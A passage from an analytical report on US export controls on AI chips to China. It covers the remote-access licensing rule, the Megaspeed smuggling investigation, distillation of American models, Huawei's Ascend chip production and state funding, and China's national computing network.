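
Much of the burden falls on suppliers, who must learn about their customers' customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about who uses its chips, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs authorisation to turn existing chips over to Chinese customers, above the threshold. Operators who already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

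Officials will review applications case by case rather than impose a ban, and they have not published the factors they will weigh. Data centres that only run commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or viewer sees next, are exempt if they report certain details to the bureau. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could benefit from this exemption.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. It gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer from China or certain other countries is not restricted. And it formally withdraws the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, including its control on model parameters. The foundry measure also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In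 The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

The rule is open to legal challenge. The bureau now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance. It had also asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rental. A data centre operator in Malaysia facing penalties for past rentals could reasonably argue that the American government had told it the rentals were allowed.

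### The first effects

Within days, at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries the rule covers. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

The effects on Chinese developers are harder to establish. Most of the detail comes from two Reuters reports, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) and *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (The Straits Times). Both rely heavily on anonymous sources.

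| Company | Reported effect | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop | Its president, Martin Lau, on the record |
| Alibaba | It could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, on the record |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.5 missed its planned release in November and could slip to early 2027 or later | Two unnamed people on the missed date, one on the forecast |
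| Moonshot | The gap between major models could double from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing | One unnamed person |
| Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance | They are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips | Four unnamed people |

The rule caused only some of this. Z.ai was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at stopping it from copying their models' outputs, according to one of the sources. The new rule could add to the delay. In late November the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims performs as well as models several times the size. Moonshot's doubled interval is a worst-case forecast. The company is unusually exposed to the rule because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The Information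 reported that it had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The three companies also haven't decided how much of their budgets to shift, because they don't yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters, and two said it was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. The companies may struggle to spend the money on domestic chips, since Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, in which case some of the money taken from Nvidia would not go to Chinese chipmakers.

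### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Smugglers often declare a buyer in a permitted country and then re-export the chips. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports the arrest of a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutions are a poor guide to how much smuggling goes undetected.

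Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how slowly enforcement can move. Its dealings with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion. The chronology comes from the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026):

1. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
2. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
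3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive.
4. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The two departments published this on 16 November 2026, the day the Commerce Department released the remote-access rule. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former chief executive had already drawn attention to the case. The departments announced no charges, and Megaspeed maintains that it has obeyed the law. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that since February 2025 Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. Police there found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations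 but warned her for giving inaccurate information, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

In the most serious allegation about enforcement, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. If so, one part of the department was approving shipments while another was investigating the customer. The newspaper also alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to loosen the limits on chip sales to China, according to the Hindustan Times article *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

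The case is difficult partly because the earlier rules had a gap. A large order of chips for Malaysia might have been for smugglers or for a business that rented computing power to Chinese customers, and the order would look the same either way. Most of the industry thought such renting was legal. The new rule requires a licence for both uses, so investigators no longer have to prove that the chips left Malaysia.

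### Copying through distillation

Besides chips, Chinese developers get training data from American companies through distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing and research behind those answers, so the developer can reach a given level of ability more cheaply. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

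Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns. It blamed several Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI has also accused people linked to Moonshot of distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, crediting original changes to the model's architecture instead. But an unnamed Reuters source claims that Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

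Anthropic's count comes from its own records, and outsiders cannot check it or how the company traced the accounts. Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Neither Anthropic's count nor the Reuters review establishes how much any particular model gained.

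Distillation partly substitutes for computing power. A developer that can train on Claude's answers needs fewer chips to stay close to the frontier, which may be one reason four years of controls did not leave Chinese models further behind. In late 2026 Chinese developers were losing access to American models' outputs and American chips at roughly the same time, so it will be difficult to tell which loss caused a given delay.

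### Whether the controls buy time or build a rival

Supporters of the controls argue that computing limits what a developer can train, so a country with fewer good chips will fall behind or at least advance more slowly. The best evidence for this is what Chinese executives have told investors. Lau said of the November rule that "it sets everyone back in China", and the president of a listed company has little reason to exaggerate bad news on an earnings call. RAND had already found Chinese firms rationing their computing in 2025. The projected growth in overseas rental also supports the argument. If the rule holds capacity near one million H100 equivalents, Chinese firms will go without the 1.8 million they were projected to add in 2027.

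Critics reply that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to stop buying American chips. By Wang's figures, Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and private firms had mostly preferred its products. Chinese officials had urged these firms to switch to domestic chips, with only partial success, and the budget shifts suggest that American rules are now persuading them. A scholar who advises the Chinese government anonymously told The Straits Times that the curbs were "a window period to grow ourselves". The reversals over the H20 and H200 probably gave companies more reason to switch, since a company planning a data centre several years ahead cannot rely on a supplier whose government changes the rules every few months.

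Jin and colleagues looked for a broader response among programmers by counting "forks", the copies developers make of a software project to work on it, for projects related to language models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy events, forks of China-associated projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for US-associated ones, and the difference was greatest around export controls. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing, such as compressing models. The comparison with the United States helps rule out a worldwide surge of interest in AI as the explanation, but causes particular to China, such as the government's promotion of open-source software over the same period, remain possible. The researchers claim only an association.

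The argument that the controls pushed China toward self-reliance is weaker as an explanation of Beijing's goals. China was designing its own supercomputer processors before the United States blocked Intel's sales in 2015, and chip independence was state policy long before 2022. The controls have changed companies' behaviour more than Beijing's goals, by giving domestic chipmakers customers they might otherwise have waited years to win.

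Chinese chip designers have customers but too little manufacturing capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, suspended some of their advanced orders after the November rule and steered them towards much older manufacturing processes, Reuters reported. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is running at 98% of capacity, according to an analyst at Maybank, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. A slowdown in 2027 therefore looks likely if the United States enforces the rule. How long it lasts depends mainly on how fast China can build factories, which depends on whether it can still buy the machines for them. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict those machines further. Controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than controls on chips, because they limit the Chinese production that the chip controls encourage.

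If the controls succeed in delaying China, American developers could use the longer lead to test their models more carefully, or simply to get further ahead. Their choice would depend on how competitors behave in a race, which is a separate question from whether the controls work.

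## Huawei's Ascend chips and the state chip funds

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Huawei is a private company that says its employees own it, but the factories that make its processors and memory have received state investment for more than a decade. Much of that money came through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund.

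### The Big Fund

The central government set up the Big Fund in 2014 to buy shares in chip companies. Investors commit capital, and a management company, Sino IC Capital, chooses the deals. The fund takes minority stakes in companies or in the joint ventures that own particular factories. When a company goes public, the fund can sell its shares and reinvest the proceeds, which a ministry cannot do with a grant.

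The fund has raised money in three rounds, of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure, around $47 billion, appears in *Intelligence Portal*, an anonymous online tracker that credits it to Reuters. All three figures are commitments, which investors pay over several years, so they are an upper limit on what the fund has spent.

The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in each phase. Other investors include the China Development Bank's investment arm, the state tobacco company, state telecoms companies and local governments. The six largest state-owned commercial banks joined in 2024 and supplied about a third of the capital for the third phase. Almost all the money therefore comes from state-controlled institutions, though only part of it comes from the government's budget.

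Most of the fund's first-phase money went to factories. The fund bought stakes in SMIC, the foundry that now makes Ascend processors, and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. It has also backed the packaging company JCET, the equipment makers Naura and AMEC, and CXMT, China's largest producer of DRAM, the working memory processors use. Huawei benefits mainly as a customer of these companies.

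Smaller funds mix state and company money more evenly. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes one registered in Shanghai in June 2026 with 3.91 billion yuan. A CXMT subsidiary holds 30% of it, an investment vehicle backed by Shanghai's state capital 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2% and AMEC 7.7%. Some companies that received state investment are now investors themselves.

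### Corruption and failed projects

In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund. It also investigated people who had worked at Sino IC Capital. A small group had been deciding how to invest very large sums in an industry where few outsiders could judge the deals.

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate whose subsidiaries the fund had backed, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. But YMTC, which developed within Unigroup, became a serious competitor in flash memory despite the parent company's mismanagement.

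The best-known failure, Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), had little to do with the Big Fund. The company planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a plant for advanced chips. A district government in Wuhan approved and backed the project, though its officials weren't equipped to assess it. HSMC ran out of money in 2020 and closed the next year without selling a chip. None of these cases shows how much of its own money the Big Fund lost.

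### Making an Ascend 950

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950. The most detailed independent account of it comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The chip comes in two versions with the same processor silicon but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", when a language model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It designed the 950DT for "decode", when the model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Decode needs faster memory because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

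SMIC makes the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern by shining light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older type and exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, which is slower and gives more chances for error. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

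If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without a defect is about e^(−*DA*), so yield drops quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield about 12%, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in its new chip, the 950, about 35%. SMIC's real yields are secret, and a manufacturer can often save a flawed die by switching off the bad part. But the drop in yield with size explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller even though it needed more computing power.

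The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies with thousands of connections to the processor. CXMT made very little of it at the start of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR therefore probably uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes a second.

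A packaging company then mounts two processor dies and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. China has long experience with packaging, and the controls cover much less of the equipment for it. However, one bad joint can ruin a package full of good parts.

Much of this supply chain was foreign until recently. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The 950 is the first flagship Ascend chip of the AI boom to depend mainly on SMIC.

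### An Ascend system and an Nvidia system

The 950DT's closest Nvidia counterpart is the B300, from the Blackwell generation. The figures below are Epoch AI's, and the prices are rough assumptions.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link speed, each direction | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
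| Price | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

Nvidia's B300 calculates almost seven times as fast as Huawei's chip, but its memory is only twice as fast and its links are slightly slower. The two chips have about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The size of Huawei's lag therefore depends heavily on what the chips are used for.

Huawei tries to make up the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a set of slides by a Huawei director (Tan, 2025), lists a peak speed of 300 petaflops for Huawei's system and 180 for Nvidia's, and total memory bandwidth of 1,229 terabytes a second for Huawei's and 576 for Nvidia's. Huawei therefore uses more than five times as many chips to get about 1.7 times the speed and twice the bandwidth.

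The CloudMatrix's disadvantage is its power consumption, which SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 at about four times that of the NVL72. That works out at a little over twice the energy per operation. For the newer Blackwell-generation B200, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) allows 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads.

The next Huawei system is supposed to connect 8,192 chips. In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Nobody can yet do that with thousands of chips, so Huawei connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data moving between pods has to share links with other traffic. This can suit a mixture-of-experts model, because engineers can spread its sub-networks over many chips and the messages between them are mostly tiny. Other jobs may spend much of their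 time waiting for data. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the design works.

Software may matter as much as any of this. The world's leading AI developers have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and programmers find it much harder to work with. Shan and colleagues show how much software can affect performance on chips from a third company, AMD. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it ran well on Nvidia chips immediately but was close to unusable on AMD's. AMD's engineers then made it more than 100 times faster on the same hardware in 26 days by rewriting software.

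### Steering buyers away from Nvidia

Private companies had mostly preferred Nvidia's chips, so the state has also tried to shift demand toward domestic ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the first public step on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States said it would license the H20. The CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to reach or disable it. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

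The security concern had some basis, since a bill before Congress would have required location checks, but the bill is not evidence that the H20 already had them. According to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, officials privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly raising doubts about security. The sources also claim that Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's technology commission, called companies that refused domestic chips traitors. If their account is right, industrial policy was the main motive, although officials could also have been sincerely concerned about security.

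Most of the later measures are known only from unnamed sources:

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CAC summons Nvidia over the H20 | Published |
| August 2025 | Regulators tell companies to halt new Nvidia orders | Reported |
| September 2025 | CAC tells companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Reported |
| September 2025 | Market regulator finds that Nvidia broke antitrust rules | Published |
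| November 2025 | New state-funded data centres must use domestic AI chips | Reported |
| December 2025 | Officials add AI chips to a list of approved domestic products | Reported |
| Early 2026 | Government allows DeepSeek to buy H200s | Reported |

According to Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc*, the September request concerned a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The request may have had little effect on buyers, because demand for the chip was already weak, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. The same article, citing two employees, reports that regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

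The order on state-funded data centres probably mattered most. By Reuters' count, these projects had attracted more than $100 billion of state money since 2021. According to the Reuters report, carried by Al Bayan as *الصين تحظر استخدام الرقائق الأجنبية في مراكز البيانات الحكومية*, centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would consider more advanced projects case by case. One private company with state funding reportedly suspended a project in the north-west. Reuters' sources did not identify the agency responsible or know whether the order applied nationwide.

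The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that officials had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, to a list of approved chips that guides purchases by government bodies and state companies. The government had not published the change.

Policy on the H200 has been less consistent. Exame (2026) reports that the government authorised DeepSeek to buy the chip early in the year. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that by May deliveries were held up by customs disputes and disagreements over American monitoring of the chip's use. Officials seem to have wanted leading developers to have some good chips without letting Nvidia win back the market.

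These permissions give the state influence over private developers it neither owns nor funds. In principle, officials could make safety testing a condition of buying chips. The reported purpose of the permissions is self-reliance, and none of these accounts mentions safety.

### DeepSeek's results on Ascend

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published code for running its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, along with figures from its own service. The code is part of DeepInfer, the software that handles users' requests. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a summary of the repository in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The licence lets anyone use and adapt the code, but a full online service needs further components, such as load balancing, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

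DeepSeek compared a system of 128 Ascend 950DTs with an unnamed "competing product". HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry think this was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. HardverFokusz's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) has the fullest version of the comparison table.

| | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend as share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens a second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
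| Decode, tokens a second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Output speed for one user, tokens a second | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

As its hardware would suggest, Ascend does worst at prefill, which depends on computing power, and better at decode, which depends on memory bandwidth, where it has half the competitor's. Software has also narrowed the gap. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes an earlier version that produced 2,469 tokens a second per chip, and cites a rule of thumb from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that one Blackwell was worth four Ascends. On these figures, one Blackwell is worth between two and three.

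These results warrant caution because DeepSeek ran both systems and chose what to publish, and the data cover only about two hours. The workload also suited a chip with limited computing power. The average prompt was 98,000 tokens long, but the system could reuse stored work for 97.2% of the input, leaving an average of roughly 2,700 new tokens to process per request.

DeepSeek calculated the revenue figures by applying its off-peak prices to traffic from a busy afternoon. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose chip prices, energy costs or maintenance costs, so the figures don't show profit either. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, an Ascend would earn about three-quarters as much as a Blackwell chip per dollar spent on the chip. UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports a Deutsche Bank estimate that DeepSeek makes a gross margin of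 about 80% on this service. The bank's analyst warns that DeepSeek may pay less for its chips than other customers do.

Still, these results come from real users, on a chip whose processor SMIC made without the best lithography machines. Chinese companies can now run a good model for the public on domestic hardware at a tolerable speed and probably at a profit.

None of this shows that Ascend chips can train such a model. Training needs far more calculation than running a finished model, which is Ascend's weak point, and one unreliable chip or link can hold up all the others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In mid-2025 RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. The Deutsche Bank analyst thinks large-scale training still depends on leading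 overseas computing, and Goldman Sachs considers frontier training the activity most exposed to export controls. A commentator in Global Times cited DeepSeek's release as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips", but the code he was praising only runs finished models.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Outsiders' estimates of Huawei's output have risen sharply. In 2025 American officials thought the company could make only around 200,000 AI chips a year, a figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese giant Tencent announces domestic AI chip push*. Bloomberg's sources, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, described a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, or about 800,000 chips, since the main Ascend chips contain two dies each. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which matches the number the *Wall Street Journal*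 reported from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The American officials' estimate now looks far too low, perhaps because they underestimated the stockpiles of foreign parts.

Even 1.5 million chips is small beside Nvidia's output. Many of the chips are weak, so Epoch AI estimates their combined peak performance as equal to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the range. In 16-bit arithmetic, 880,000 H100s provide roughly 870 exaflops. MIIT needs to add about 1,640 exaflops of intelligent computing a year to reach its 2030 target. It has not disclosed whether it counts in 16-bit operations, but if it does, Huawei's 2026 output would supply about half of that yearly addition.

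Analysts disagree about the main bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which don't use HBM, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

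Liang has told investors that the shortage is in advanced chip manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also stresses SMIC's poor yields and limited capacity. Liang told investors that Chinese chips are otherwise only about two years behind, while Epoch AI says three to four. He is a Huawei customer with a stake in its success, but he has better access to the chips than Epoch AI does.

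The disagreement is partly about how many advanced wafers China produces, and estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, and calculated that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them. The *Wall Street Journal* gave a figure of about 30,000 a month for China as a whole in 2025. Nikkei Asia, according to Exame, put current production below 20,000. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei has enough processor silicon and is limited by memory, whereas Nikkei's lower figure would mean it is short of both. The sources may be defining "advanced" differently, and SMIC doesn't publish a figure that would settle the question.

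China's chipmakers aim to produce 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, which is a very ambitious target. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admits that it cannot meet demand. The earlier launch will help less if Huawei cannot make enough of the chips. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, when Huawei's slower processors will be almost as large a handicap. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking dies on top of each other, but it does not expect to do this in Ascend chips until 2030.

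### State money, private demand and American controls

The strongest argument for the Big Fund is that it invested in SMIC years before the United States restricted AI chips, when few private investors would have paid for a foundry so far behind TSMC. Without SMIC and CXMT, Huawei would have had no other suppliers once its foreign supplies ran down. The state could pay for factories, but it could not buy the lithography machines that foreign governments had barred from sale. After ten years of state investment, Huawei's best chip of 2025 still contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory.

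Orders from private companies pay for producing the chips in volume. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba alone has set aside 380 billion yuan for AI and computing infrastructure, according to Exame, which is more than the third phase of the Big Fund, though the two sums buy different things. Engineers at private companies also did much of the software work, including the code that DeepSeek released for free.

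The effects of American controls and Chinese pressure are harder to separate, because both hit Nvidia at about the same time. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's share of the Chinese market was a third of Nvidia's in 2024 and equal to it in 2025, at about 40% each, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Sigrid Wang's figure of 55% for Nvidia in 2025 would make the change smaller. Washington required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and by August Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. Either could explain much of the shift. By 2026 the United States was willing to license the H200 but China was keeping it out, so Chinese policy was probably doing more than American policy to protect Huawei's home market.

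The controls also harm Huawei by restricting the memory and machines it needs to serve the customers it has gained. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is therefore a good test of what state investment can still achieve. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI expects that if CXMT succeeds, Huawei will produce about as much computing power with Chinese memory in 2028 as it did in 2026 with the help of foreign stockpiles.

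## The national computing network

China's government wants to link the data centres that house these chips, so that a job submitted in one city can run on idle processors in another. The scheme was originally meant to move computing to regions with cheap power. Since the American export controls, it has also become a way to get more work out of a limited supply of chips.

### From cheap power to a network

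The government launched "East Data, West Computing" in February 2022. Most customers for computing are in eastern China, where data centres are expensive to build, while western provinces have land and energy to spare. The scheme has eight national hubs, regions where officials want data centres to concentrate, with ten clusters inside them. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described the layout in the Party journal *Qiushi*, in an article translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

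The government chose Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, as a hub in 2021, before it had any large server halls. By the end of 2025 the city had more than 110 exaflops, about 7% of the national total for intelligent computing, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Inner Mongolia offers electricity at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour and air cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months of the year. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence there, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

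Much of the western power comes from wind and solar, so the supply varies. In May 2026 a 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying a data-centre park at Zhongwei, in Ningxia. Its expected output of 970 million kilowatt-hours a year averages only 111 megawatts, enough for perhaps 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Wind power is supposed to cover the hours when the panels produce nothing.

The hubs hold more than 80% of China's intelligent computing capacity. Several of them are in the east, including one around Beijing, so that figure is not the share that has moved west.

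In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Central guidelines repeated the goal in October, as Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported. More than 70 long-distance links already connect the hubs with other regions. On 26 November MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC issued a plan for faster links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*.

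The state telecoms companies build and run much of the network. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and 42 smaller computing sites, some still under construction. It also rents out other owners' idle capacity through the same scheduling system.

### How a job moves through it

The processors stay where they are, and the network carries data and instructions to them. People's Daily gives the example of a CT scan at a hospital in Jingzhou, in Hubei. Combined with a China Mobile product manager's description of scheduling, the route looks roughly like this:

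1. A radiologist uploads the images to a diagnostic program that uses an AI model.
2. Scheduling software sorts the job by its urgency, the customer's budget and the type of chip the program needs.
3. The software sends the job to a centre with suitable chips free. The delay on the line is about 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within the province and 10 between Wuhan and the national hubs.
4. The centre runs the model and returns a preliminary assessment. The radiologist has it within ten seconds of uploading the scan.

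People's Daily credits the network for this speed, but distance hardly matters for a job like this, since ten milliseconds is a thousandth of ten seconds. File size matters more, because 300 megabytes of images would take 2.4 seconds to send over a one-gigabit line even if the data centre were next door. Short delays are important for remote surgery or self-driving cars. MIIT wants networks with a one-millisecond delay to cover more than 75% of cities' needs by 2028, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

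Training jobs can wait in a queue, so a small company could send its data to Gansu, let the job run for two weeks and download the result. Even a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would take under six hours to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link that carried nothing else. Remote training works well as long as one data centre has enough chips for the whole job.

Splitting one training run between distant centres is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results throughout. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through glass fibre, thousands of times longer than it takes to cross a building. Sending the data also takes time. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each site sends a 16-bit correction per parameter, a single exchange takes four seconds at 400 gigabits a second. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by letting each site calculate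 while it sends, or by exchanging results less often.

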